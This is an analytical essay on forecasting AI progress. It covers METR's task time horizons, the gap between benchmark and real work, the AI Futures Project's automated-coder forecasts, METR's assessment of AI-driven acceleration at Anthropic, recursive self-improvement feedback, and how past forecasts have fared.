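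The task length at which agents succeed 80% of the time grew slowly because agents improved proportionally more on the 4–8 hour tasks than on the 2–4 hour ones, which flattened the curve of success against task length. Impossible requests have a similar effect. If a tenth of tasks fail whatever the agent does, then 80% success overall requires 89% success on the rest, and no agent can exceed 90% overall. Slow growth at 80% is bad news for anyone who wants to leave agents unsupervised on their present tasks, but it is much weaker evidence that the agents' abilities are growing slowly.

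### A constant gap and a growing gap

If real tasks are as hard for AI as test tasks c times as long, a constant c delays every threshold by log₂(c) doublings. If the real horizon has a longer doubling time, c itself keeps growing. With doubling times of 3.6 months for tests and 7.6 months for real work, the gap doubles every

1/(1/3.6 − 1/7.6) = 6.8 months.

The next table compares the two cases. It starts the benchmark horizon at 40 hours and the real horizon at 2.7 hours, the October value under a constant hazard rate.

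| Threshold at 50% success | Benchmark tasks | Real tasks, constant gap | Real tasks, growing gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| One working month (167 hours) | 7 months | 21 months | 45 months |
| One working year (2,000 hours) | 20 months | 34 months | 73 months |

A constant gap adds 14 months to the forecast, whether the threshold is a working month or a working year. A growing gap adds about three years for a working month and more than four for a working year. A forecaster can therefore correct for a constant gap after measuring it once, but correcting for a growing gap requires knowing how it changes.

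OpenAI's data are compatible with both cases, because the doubling time for real work could be anywhere from under four months to more than seven. A company could narrow this range by keeping a fixed sample of its researchers' requests, including vague ones, and running every new model on it. People would have to grade the results, because limiting the sample to requests a program can score would leave out the work most likely to lag behind. The company would also need to keep the sample out of the models' training data, or the gap could appear to close even if agents got no better at new requests.

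## How do forecasters allow for AI speeding up its own development?

All the forecasts described so far assume that the pace of progress doesn't depend on what AI can already do. A similar assumption was safe for the Human Genome Project, because sequencing one stretch of DNA did almost nothing to speed up the next. It is less safe for AI, because a system that can write code and run experiments can help its developers build a better one. Each completed subtask may therefore speed up work on the rest.

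Suppose the remaining work would take 24 months at the old pace. At double speed it takes 12. If the speed starts at double and doubles again after six months, the first six months cover 12 months' worth of work. The other 12 months' worth takes three months at four times the old pace, so the total is nine months. (If the speed rises smoothly instead of jumping, the total is seven and a half.)

In that example the speed depends on the calendar, so rising budgets could produce the speedup as easily as AI could. With real feedback, the speed depends on how much of the work is done. Suppose it rises steadily as the work is completed, from the old pace to five times that pace. The first half of the work then takes 8.2 months and the second half 3.7, for a total of about 12 months. Most of the saving comes near the end, where the hardest subtasks tend to be, so this calculation is too optimistic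 if AI helps least with those.

### From a time horizon to an automated coder

The AI Futures Project has allowed for AI speeding up its own development in its forecasts since AI 2027. The *Timelines Forecast* for that scenario, from April 2025, estimates when a "superhuman coder" will arrive, meaning an AI system that can do the work of a company's best programmers much faster and more cheaply. One of its two methods extends the trend in METR's time horizon until the horizon reaches the length the forecasters think such a system needs.

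The second method starts from the date when AI will reach the top of the scale on RE-Bench, the set of research engineering tasks that METR also uses. The forecasters then add time for AI to gain skills that RE-Bench doesn't test, such as working in very large codebases, working without automatic feedback and handling several connected projects at once. They estimate separately how much progress each skill still requires. This is more informative than a single allowance for "real-world difficulty", because critics can dispute each estimate. But the estimates are mostly judgement, and the list can omit something important.

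Both methods then assume that research speeds up along the way, as in the example where the pace depends on the work done. An early improvement therefore shortens every later stage, and an early mistake in estimating how much AI helps makes the forecast for every later stage too short or too long.

The later AI Futures Model, from around the start of 2026, makes the feedback more explicit. It tracks effective compute, which is the computing power used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. As effective compute grows, AI becomes more capable, takes over more of the coding and speeds up research. That research improves the algorithms, which raises effective compute again.

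The main milestone in this model is the automated coder. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines it as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. AI could reach this point while people were still better at some of the work, because the company compares them as whole workforces. According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the forecasters use time horizons to set how much effective compute the automated coder requires. Someone who thinks METR's tasks miss important skills can require a longer horizon, which could explain thresholds as long as 125 working years.

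### The dispute over the 2025 forecast

The most detailed criticism of AI 2027's forecast is *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, by the pseudonymous computational physicist titotal (2025). Much of it concerns the superexponential curve, as *The practical value of flawed models* notes. Eli Lifland, one of AI 2027's forecasters, released an updated model shortly before the critique appeared. In titotal's view, the update dealt with some of the objections, but most of them still stood.

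The shape of the curve strongly affects the forecast. In the curve from the section on thresholds, each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. With a first doubling of 110 days, AI goes from a 16-hour horizon to 125 working years in 847 days. If its horizon today were a thousand times shorter, just under a minute, the same curve would reach 125 years only five and a half months later. With a constant doubling time, the delay would be three years. A forecast based on the accelerating curve therefore depends little on the measurement of AI's current horizon.

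Lifland replied that the model was imperfect but the least bad one available, and that publishing it let other people see where the dates came from and improve on them. titotal wanted a model to have a strong conceptual justification, or be checked against existing data, before anyone based decisions on it. According to *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, much of the disagreement is about how closely a model has to match past data, and titotal sometimes demanded too much.

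Lifland's reply is a good reason to publish the model but a weaker reason to trust the date it predicts, because even the best available model can be poor. The critique was possible only because the forecasters had released their code and assumptions.

### How the dates changed in 2026

Lifland says in an interview, AXRP's *50* (2026), that AI 2027's timeline was close to the median forecast of its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, when the team began writing. That left about a 50% chance of a later date, though people often read the title as a prediction. When the new model appeared, news reports treated its dates as a major change of mind. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, answered that their medians had moved gradually. The model's equations give different dates depending on whose judgements go into them, and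 to avoid confusion they changed its website to open with Kokotajlo's settings instead of Lifland's.

Since then the dates have moved earlier. Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder moved from late 2029, when the model came out, to mid-2028 in the first update of 2026, about three months later. Lifland's moved by a similar amount. By August the team's forecasts had moved slightly earlier again, although the forecasters said the improvements in their model and evidence mattered more than the change in dates.

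*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved its forecast by more than a year, and the first reason it lists is a switch to METR's Time Horizon 1.1, whose revised tasks had shortened the measured doubling time. Some of the move therefore probably reflects better measurement of AI systems that already existed rather than faster progress in those three months.

In February 2026, Thomas Kwa built a simpler model with eight adjustable numbers, based on the AI Futures Model and described in METR's *Notes*. It predicts that AI will automate 99% of AI research and development in about 2032, which is a later date for a harder target. The two dates are compatible, since a company could prefer AI to its software engineers years before AI could also choose the experiments and interpret the results.

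### What METR found at Anthropic

These models need a figure for how much AI already speeds up research, and forecasters long had to rely on guesses or companies' own surveys. On 5 November 2026 METR published an assessment of Anthropic that draws on internal data. METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to passages Mowshowitz quotes, they saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of algorithmic efficiency and training compute, headcounts and internal surveys, and interviewed about 15 key staff.

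METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general score that combines many benchmarks. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. From all the evidence, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though it said a true multiple of 1.3 or 3 wouldn't be surprising. At those two multiples, progress that would have taken 24 months at the old pace would take about 18 months or eight months.

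Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's estimate that about 80% of the acceleration comes from AI, with a lot of uncertainty. If the pace has doubled from 1 to 2, AI would account for 0.8 of the increase and other causes for 0.2. Those other causes were probably more important in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

Anthropic reported a speed-up of 1.7 times when it released Haiku 5.5. METR's estimate is higher because it includes newer models that nobody outside the company can use. The Indian Express reports that three of these finished training between July and October.

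METR's published time horizons give forecasters little sign so far that progress has doubled in speed. The horizons rose from about six minutes in May 2024 to 320 minutes in November 2025, doubling every three months or so. Over the next year they rose to roughly 40 hours, doubling about every four months. This doesn't rule out a doubling in speed, because METR changed its tasks in between and the public record leaves out the internal models.

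METR gives other reasons for caution. The news agency AP reports that the acceleration might apply only to tasks that a program or a language model can grade, not to messier work. Growth before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow. If the normal rate was 20% higher than the one METR measured, the estimate falls from 1.9 to 1.6. The estimate could also be too low, partly because further automation may already be adding to the pace.

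Outsiders can't settle any of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster, and he accepted that removing them makes METR's work harder to check.

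Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement. METR takes no payment for such work, although AI companies give it access to their models. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR also contradicted Anthropic, concluding that the company's public risk report from August had understated the acceleration.

### Why faster researchers don't mean equally fast progress

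In informal polls in October, Anthropic staff who used its most capable internal model reported being, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR considered this very weak evidence. People had put little effort into their answers, and making individuals faster doesn't speed up a whole company by the same amount.

METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic's use of a staff survey in May, objecting to its small sample and the way it framed its questions, and citing earlier research on how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions. METR's *Featured Research* describes a separate survey of 349 technical workers, who reported that AI had raised the value of their work by a median of 1.4 to 2 times, and warns that even this may be too high.

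When AI makes individual engineers faster, AI progress as a whole speeds up by much less. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that making engineering 1.6 times faster speeds up overall progress by only 1.15 to 1.2 times. Engineering is only part of research labour, and improving algorithms also takes computing power for experiments. Better algorithms produce perhaps 60% to 80% of AI progress, and the rest comes from larger training runs and more data. These figures are consistent if algorithmic progress became 25% faster, since 60% to 80% of 25% is 15% to 20%.

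METR estimates that overall progress became 1.9 times as fast, and is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. If the parts of progress that don't come from algorithms kept their old pace, the same calculation implies that algorithmic progress became 2.1 to 2.5 times as fast.

Forecasters can't infer the pace of research directly from the amount of code that staff produce, because coding is only part of the job. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) argues from this that AI had more than doubled each researcher's effective output, if the code was as good and as concise as before. Some of his colleagues at METR disagree, and even Kwa doesn't equate eight times as much code with eight times as much research.

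### Can the feedback sustain itself?

A forecaster also needs to know whether one doubling of the pace will lead to another. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask under what conditions AI progress would keep accelerating even if the number of researchers and computing power stayed fixed. Better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI does more research. But new ideas usually get harder to find as a field advances, which slows the process.

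They express each link as an elasticity, the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by 1%. The strength of the loop, S, is a product of three factors:

S = return to research × effect of AI capability on research effort × effect of better algorithms on AI capability.

The return to research, S, is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort, when both rates are steady. It is low when ideas quickly become harder to find. If S is above 1, each improvement makes the next improvement of the same percentage come sooner, and progress accelerates even if no other input grows. If S is below 1, progress slows unless developers add people or computing power.

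In a rough calibration, S passes 1 if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raises research productivity by at least 15%. Reports of how much AI helps engineers suggest a gain of about 9% per point since coding agents appeared, which puts S at about 0.6. As a rule of thumb, the time horizon doubles with every five index points, so research productivity would have to double each time the horizon doubles for S to pass 1. At 9% per point, it rises only about 1.5 times.

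Feedback with S at 0.6 can still make progress much faster. Suppose researchers and computing power keep growing steadily and would produce algorithmic progress at a pace of 1 by themselves. Feedback adds 0.6 to the pace, the extra progress adds 0.6 of that, and so on:

1 + 0.6 + 0.36 + … = 1/(1 − 0.6) = 2.5.

The same formula gives the eventual pace for other values of S, if S stays constant:

| Strength of the loop, S | Eventual pace of algorithmic progress |
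|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 1.4 |
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.6 | 2.5 |
| 0.8 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 10 |
| 1 or more | Keeps accelerating |

If algorithms account for 60–80% of AI progress and improve 2.5 times as fast as before, while the rest keeps its old pace, overall progress becomes 1.9 to 2.2 times as fast. That is close to the doubling METR estimates for Anthropic. The match may be luck, because the inputs are rough and feedback takes time to have its full effect. But it shows that progress can double without self-sustaining acceleration, so a forecaster who accepts METR's estimate needn't expect another doubling.

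The table also shows that a value of S below 1 is little reassurance. Raising S from 0.6 to 0.8 would double the eventual pace again, and nobody can measure S precisely enough to tell those values apart. Estimates of overall algorithmic improvement range from 3.5 to ten times a year, and Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much computing power companies use to run AI for research. They also say that the gain per index point has been rising. In METR's *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), two of the economists involved describe the calibration as very loose and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Both work at METR, so their model and the Anthropic assessment aren't fully independent.

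S could also rise above 1 for a while and then fall. AI may be especially good at improving one part of the process, such as the low-level code that runs calculations on chips. If that code is already 50% efficient, its speed can at most double, and further gains have to come from somewhere else. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. During a spurt, the trend would look superexponential, and extending it would give much too early a date.

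The effect on other work is uncertain even if S stays above 1. AI could rapidly get better at optimising algorithms without improving as fast at tasks that are hard to check, because only the skills used in AI research speed up further AI development. In that case, forecasters should use the accelerating curve to predict when AI will be able to do AI research, but allow for a growing gap between that ability and its ability at other work when predicting when it will be able to do most jobs.

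### Could money explain the speed-up?

Spending can also make a trend steeper. *METR Time Horizons* notes that time horizons grew about threefold a year before 2024 and about tenfold a year afterwards. If reinforcement learning explains the change, as Hilton suggested, companies got a burst of progress by moving money into a neglected method, much as the Human Genome Project's managers did with sequencing.

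METR's finding about training compute is evidence against the simplest version of this explanation for the past year. But companies also spend money on staff, experiments and running their own models as research assistants. That last kind of spending is hard to classify. If Anthropic's research sped up because it ran far more copies of Claude, AI did the extra work, but the pace still depends on a budget that can't grow at the same rate forever.

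Growing revenue helps pay for all this. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, finds that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and at a yearly rate of eight times in early 2026. Much of this apparent acceleration comes from adding together companies that grow at different rates. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three to four times a year and Anthropic's about ten times. If one company starts with 90% of revenue and grows 3.5 times a year, and the other starts with 10% and grows ten times a year, their total grows 4.2 times in the first year, 5.1 in the second and 6.6 in the third, even though neither company's growth rate changes.

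More capable AI can also bring in more revenue, which companies can spend on computing power and data to improve it further. Cunningham and colleagues add the strengths of these economic loops to S in their model. If S is 0.6, economic loops with a combined strength of 0.4 would bring the total to 1, enough for acceleration to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues expect the larger economic loops to be slower.

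### What to change in a forecast

Forecasters first need to avoid counting the same speed-up twice. METR's reported doubling time of 3.6 months comes from a period when companies were already using AI to build AI, so the trend already includes part of that help. Halving the doubling time because METR found a doubled pace at Anthropic would count that part again. Halving makes more sense for a forecaster who starts from an older trend, but even then, the faster growth in time horizons began in 2024, well before the acceleration METR dates to October 2025.

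If AI caused the speed-up, the forecaster should make the future pace depend on how capable AI has become, and estimate S. If higher spending caused it, the pace should depend on forecasts of budgets, chips and electricity, and should fall when their growth slows. The next table starts from a 40-hour horizon and a doubling time of 3.6 months. In the second column, spending growth slows and the pace halves after a year. In the third, feedback doubles the pace at the end of each year.

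| Threshold | Pace stays the same | Pace halves after a year | Pace doubles each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One working month | 7 months | 7 months | 7 months |
| One working year | 20 months | 29 months | 16 months |
| 125 working years | 45 months | 79 months | 26 months |

The cause of the change in pace doesn't affect when AI reaches the nearest threshold, because AI gets there before the pace changes. It moves the date for the furthest threshold by more than four years. The argument about feedback therefore matters mainly to forecasters who require a horizon much longer than a month.

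A slowdown in spending would help to show whether money or AI is driving progress. If progress slowed by as much as the growth in computing power and staff, money was probably the main cause. Progress should slow by less if AI were driving it, at least until the feedback reached its own limits. Before then, companies could help by publishing how much they spend on researchers, experiments and running AI for research, and what share of technical advances AI produced. Cunningham and colleagues ask for these figures, which would let outsiders estimate S without seeing the methods that Anthropic wants to keep secret.

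## How have forecasts from AI task trends turned out?

METR published its first trend line in March 2025, so we can now compare it with later models. The table extends Claude 3.7 Sonnet's one-hour horizon from February 2025 at two rates, the seven-month (207-day) doubling time that Kwa and colleagues measured and the four-month doubling time that they thought possible.

| Model | Released | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months | METR's estimate |
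|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 2.5 hours | 4.7 hours | 5.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 3.2 hours | 7.2 hours | About 12 hours |

The seven-month trend was much too slow. Claude Opus 4.5 came out about seven months earlier than that trend predicted for a model with its time horizon, and Claude Opus 4.6 about 13 months earlier. The four-month rate was far more accurate, but *METR Time Horizons* points out that only six data points supported it in March 2025, so Kwa and colleagues had good reason not to lead with it.

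METR changed its tasks in January 2026 and corrected its fitting method in March, so these values don't all come from the same procedure. But the new tasks didn't cause the forecast error, which also appears on the original tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon on those tasks was 56 minutes. Extending the seven-month doubling trend from there gives 2.3 hours for Claude Opus 4.5, but METR measured 4.8 hours.

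The starting value is a bigger worry. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon could have been as high as 106 minutes, the top of its margin of error, and if even the slow trend starts there, it stays within METR's margins of error for both later models. But it then reaches only 15 hours by November 2026, and recent models can reportedly complete tasks of about 40 hours.

### Two forecasters who changed their minds

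Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, made the opposite mistake in early 2025. He thought AI companies might progress very fast by scaling up reinforcement learning, perhaps reaching a horizon of eight hours by August. GPT-5 came out that month with a horizon of two hours and 17 minutes. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he cut his probability that AI could fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to 15%.

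He also forecast that the horizon would double about every 170 days for the next two years. It had doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 over the longer record, but he suspected that one model, o3, might have caused a one-off jump. Doubling every 170 days from GPT-5's horizon gives 15 to 16 hours by late November 2026, less than half the horizon reported for recent models.

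About half of Greenblatt's shortfall, measured in doublings, comes from his starting point. METR later raised its estimate for GPT-5 from 138 minutes to 214 minutes, and applying the same doubling time to the higher figure gives a forecast of 24 hours.

Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast on 14 January 2026 that the longest horizon METR reported that year would be 24 hours. She gave a 20% chance that it would be under about 15 hours and a 20% chance that it would be over about 40. The long-run trend implied slightly under 20 hours, and she added a few hours in case the recent, faster rate continued.

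Seven weeks later she judged this much too low. METR had estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Of the 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours, the model had solved 14 at least some of the time, but only four reliably. She now guessed that the time horizon would be more than 100 hours by the end of the year, though it might not be possible to measure one that long.

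By late November the reported horizon was about 40 hours, at the top of Cotra's original range and well below her new guess. The new guess could still turn out right if a model released in December has a horizon two and a half times as long. Greenblatt and Cotra both revised in the right direction after a real surprise, but he clearly went too far and she may have too.

### Horizons without written reasoning

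Most recent AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, which is a large part of how they handle long problems. *Think Fast* measured a time horizon for models that have to answer immediately. Using data up to April 2026, it forecast that this horizon could exceed seven minutes by 2028 and reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

In September 2026, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* put the new model's time horizon without chain of thought (CoT, the model's written reasoning) at probably 15 to 40 minutes. If that is right, AI passed the level forecast for 2028 more than a year early and may already have reached the level forecast for 2030.

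The estimate is fragile because GPT-6 Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the 37 benchmarks, and the tests had too few long tasks that it might fail. The researchers therefore added ten imaginary benchmarks, with tasks of two to 96 hours, and assumed the model would score zero on all of them. This cut the estimated horizon from 150 minutes to 19. Instead removing the benchmarks on which the model scored near 100% gave an estimate of about nine minutes.

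A less favorable comparison in the same analysis uses only the 16 benchmarks where GPT-6 Astra's results vary enough to give a horizon. Its median horizon on these is two to three minutes, about the same as the earlier GPT-5.5's overall figure of three minutes. That median is probably too low, because it leaves out the benchmarks on which GPT-6 Astra did best. The model improved on most of the tests, sometimes hugely. Still, the size of the forecast's error depends mostly on tasks that don't exist yet.

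### AI 2027, graded by its authors

The AI Futures Project's scenario AI 2027 contained many dated predictions. In February 2026, the group compared those for 2025 with what had happened, scoring each by how fast AI had progressed relative to the scenario. *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) puts the overall pace at about 65% of the scenario's.

That figure depends on how the authors weighted the predictions. Averaging over individual predictions gives 75%, but seven of the 15 were about computing power, so they averaged over categories instead. The worst miss was on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems. AI 2027 predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best score was 74.5%. OpenAI's yearly revenue was about $20 billion, slightly ahead of the predicted $18 billion.

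Progress on the time horizon ran at 0.66 times the pace of the line that AI 2027 published, but that line contained an error. Progress was almost exactly as fast as predicted, at 1.04 times the pace, when compared with a typical run of the underlying model in which a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027.

The forecast's good grade is unlikely to last. In the same run, the 80% horizon reaches about 120 hours (three working weeks) at the end of 2026. Recent models reportedly have a 50% horizon of about 40 hours, and an 80% horizon is always shorter than a 50% one. So unless a December model has a far longer horizon, AI will finish the year at least 1.6 doublings behind the forecast. Superexponential and exponential curves looked much alike in the first year but have begun to diverge in the second.

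In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* raised the estimate of the overall pace to 70–90%. AI progress probably did catch up somewhat, but the update also no longer counted the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, which included the large miss on SWE-bench Verified. Because the two grades cover different sets of predictions, the difference between them is a poor measure of acceleration.

AI 2027 also overestimated how much AI was already helping researchers in early 2025. The AI Futures Project explains that the scenario's authors didn't yet know about METR's randomised trial, in which experienced programmers took longer on tasks when they could use AI tools. AI 2027 predicts that AI will be making software research 1.9 times as fast at the end of 2026. METR found that progress at Anthropic roughly doubled, mostly because of AI, which suggests that this prediction may turn out close for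 at least one company, although the two figures measure slightly different things.

### Surveys and forecasting panels

Forecasts by a few well-known people may be unrepresentative. A survey by the AI Digest collected predictions for the end of 2025 from 421 people, most of them early in careers in AI and half of them expecting machines that outperform workers at every task by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports the results:

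| Measure | At the time of the forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (human expert = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench, security competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 41% |
| Yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

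These are good forecasts for measures that were changing so fast, and they were too high on some benchmarks and too low on others. OpenAI announced o3 shortly after the survey opened, which raised two of the starting scores a lot and helped anyone who answered late. Epoch AI thinks people missed on Cybench partly because they relied on how hard the test seemed instead of extending its trend. The median revenue forecast was about half the actual figure. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, Kokotajlo and his AI 2027 co-author Thomas Larsen did worst on RE-Bench, where they expected faster progress than occurred.

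A more cautious panel underestimated the time horizon. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people who have excelled in forecasting competitions) to predict the longest 80% time horizon METR would report by the end of the year. The longest at that point was 1.5 hours. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the median predictions as 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. The experts' median implies a doubling time of about seven months, the same as METR's original trend.

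Before the survey closed, METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's 80% horizon at three hours and six minutes. That exceeded the public's forecast for December and was 18 minutes short of the experts'. In earlier models, the 80% horizon was between a tenth and a fifth of the 50% horizon. If that ratio still holds and recent models have a 50% horizon of 40 hours, their 80% horizon is now four to eight hours.

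The panel's longer-range forecasts look worse. The median expert expected AI to reach an 80% horizon of eight hours in 2030, while superforecasters expected 2028 and the public 2037. Eight hours is 1.2 doublings from 3.4 hours, so the experts' two medians together imply that growth would slow sharply after 2026. On the estimate above, AI may already be close to eight hours.

Forecasts of general AI are harder to score. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the typical date for the first general AI system was about fifty years away in 2020, but by 2025 it had moved to the early 2030s. Most of that shift came before METR published its first time horizon, so the task trend can't explain most of it. The shift doesn't show that the new date is right, but it does show that earlier forecasters were surprised, because anyone who had expected to move their date by decades should have done so immediately.

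### Where the errors came from

Forecasts of the horizon are easier to compare if we express each error in doublings. A plus sign in the table means AI progressed further than forecast.

| Forecast | Made | Horizon expected | Outcome | Error in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt's fast scenario | Early 2025 | 8 hours by August 2025 | 2.3 hours | −1.8 |
| Seven-month trend | March 2025 | 3.2 hours by February 2026 | About 12 hours | +1.9 |
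| Greenblatt, 170-day doubling | August 2025 | 16 hours by November 2026 | About 40 hours | +1.4 |
| Cotra's first forecast | January 2026 | 24 hours by the end of 2026 | About 40 hours so far | +0.7 |
| Cotra's second forecast | March 2026 | Over 100 hours by the end of 2026 | About 40 hours so far | −1.3 or more |
| AI 2027, typical run (80% success) | April 2025 | 120 hours by the end of 2026 | Under 40 hours so far | −1.6 or more |

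At METR's latest rate, an error of one doubling is less than four months of progress, so most of these forecasts were off by four to seven months. That is respectable for forecasts made up to 20 months ahead. But they all concern the same curve over the same two years, so they aren't independent tests. Anyone who happened to assume a doubling time of about four months would have beaten almost everyone.

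The largest error in forecasts that were too slow came from the assumed growth rate. Forecasters who used the seven-month doubling time were averaging over years when AI was improving more slowly, and neither better measurement nor more tasks would have prevented the error. Among forecasts that were too fast, AI 2027's typical run assumed superexponential growth, and so far the time horizon hasn't accelerated enough to match it.

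Noise matters most when a forecaster reacts to a single model's result. A commenter on *METR Time Horizons* noticed that Claude Opus 4.6's 80% horizon was on the straight line through o3 and GPT-5.2, although its 50% horizon had jumped. Some METR staff also suspected that noise had inflated the 50% figures for recent models. That would help explain why Cotra's second forecast, which started from the 12-hour figure, now looks high.

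Choosing the period is a harder problem, because better measurement doesn't help. The next table extends Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon of 5.3 hours at each of METR's three doubling times from January 2026.

| Models used | Doubling time | Early September 2026 | Late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 197 days | 14 hours | 19 hours |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 24 hours | 36 hours |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 48 hours | 89 hours |

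The reported figure of about 40 hours rules out the forecast from the longest record, but which of the other two did better depends on the date used. METR plots models by release date, and GPT-6 Astra came out in early September, which favours the forecast from the shortest record. If 40 hours was still the best available in late November, the forecast from the record since 2023 did better.

A short record isn't always better. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, extends Anthropic's revenue growth over a few months of 2026 and finds that the company's revenue would equal world GDP by early 2028. Extrapolating from a short period picks up a change of pace quickly, but it also treats a few good months as a permanent trend. Forecasters could show results for several periods, as METR did, and treat the spread between them as part of the uncertainty.

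### Why these scores don't test the arrival date

In the AI Digest survey, people who expected machines to outperform all workers by 2030 forecast the benchmarks about as well as people who expected it later. The second group did slightly better, but the difference could be due to chance. Epoch AI points out that two people can expect the same benchmark scores and still disagree by decades about when such machines will arrive, because they disagree about what the scores mean.

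This limits how much we can learn about arrival from a correct forecast of the horizon. Suppose someone thinks early and late arrival are equally likely, and gives a 40-hour horizon by the end of 2026 a 60% chance if AI arrives early and a 50% chance if it arrives late. Seeing that horizon should raise their probability of early arrival from 50% to only about 55%. The result would be stronger evidence if people who expect late arrival had also predicted that the horizon would stall, but many of them didn't.

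Researchers had noticed this gap before most of the results came in. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) describes a pilot survey of eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters. METR ran the survey with the Forecasting Research Institute because people disagreed so much about what measurements of AI's research ability imply. METR has also found that AI agents perform substantially worse when graders judge the work as a whole instead of running automatic checks.

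Cotra and Greenblatt disagree in this way. Cotra argues that people can usually split a month of software work into smaller pieces, and that a year-long project may be little more than a collection of tasks that take a few weeks each. In an extreme version of this view, teams of AI agents that could reliably do 80-hour tasks could make steady progress on projects of any size. She thinks this probably won't fully work, because dividing up a six-month project cleanly enough might take two months. Greenblatt expected a gap of about two years between AI that is 80% reliable on month-long benchmark tasks and AI that automates research engineering. We couldn't tell which of them is right from an 80-hour horizon, even if someone had forecast it accurately.

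Few people have made dated forecasts of arrival itself, and the main ones are still unresolved. Anthropic told the US government in March 2025 that it expected AI with the abilities of Nobel Prize winners in most fields by late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* turns this forecast into checkable conditions and expresses doubt that AI will meet them in time. A two-year scorecard of Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness* does not grade the essay's forecast of AGI by 2027. It notes strong coding agents but no demonstration that AI can carry out research from start to finish.

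### What a fair test would need

A forecaster should write down two separate predictions: when the measure will reach a threshold, and how long after that the technology will arrive. Greenblatt's forecast for Redwood Research does this. He gave a 25% chance that AI would be 80% reliable on month-long tasks by the start of 2028, then allowed about two years for AI to automate research engineering and another 3 to 18 months for the rest of AI research. Once AI reaches that threshold, anyone can start checking the second prediction.

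Scoring only the final date could reward a bad inference. Suppose someone forecasts that AI will reach a month-long task horizon in 2029 and that an automated coder will follow immediately. If AI reaches that horizon in 2027 but the coder still arrives in 2029, the final date is right only because the forecaster placed the horizon two years too late and underestimated the delay between the two by two years.

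People also need to agree on how to recognise arrival. Cotra's January forecasts gave a 10% chance that AI would almost fully automate AI research by the end of 2026. Her criterion was that the leading company could dismiss all its technical staff and its progress would slow by less than 25%. This is precise, but no company is going to run the test. The Forecasting Research Institute instead asks when most of its panel will agree that AGI exists, and the experts' median answer is 2050. That question will have a clear answer, but it measures the panel's opinion. A more practical criterion would be a trial in which AI maintains a large piece of software for three months without human programmers.

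Forecasters could also track something closer to the target. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* now gives most weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers, because it is easier to say what uplift an automated coder would provide than what time horizon it would have. The simple version of the method assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's estimates were an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a threshold of 20 and a doubling time of five months, so

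time left = 5 × log₂((20 − 1)/(2 − 1)) ≈ 21 months.

The formula depends on uplift, which nobody measures well. It gives 33 months if uplift was 1.2 in August, and 13 months if uplift was 4, as Anthropic's staff reported in April.

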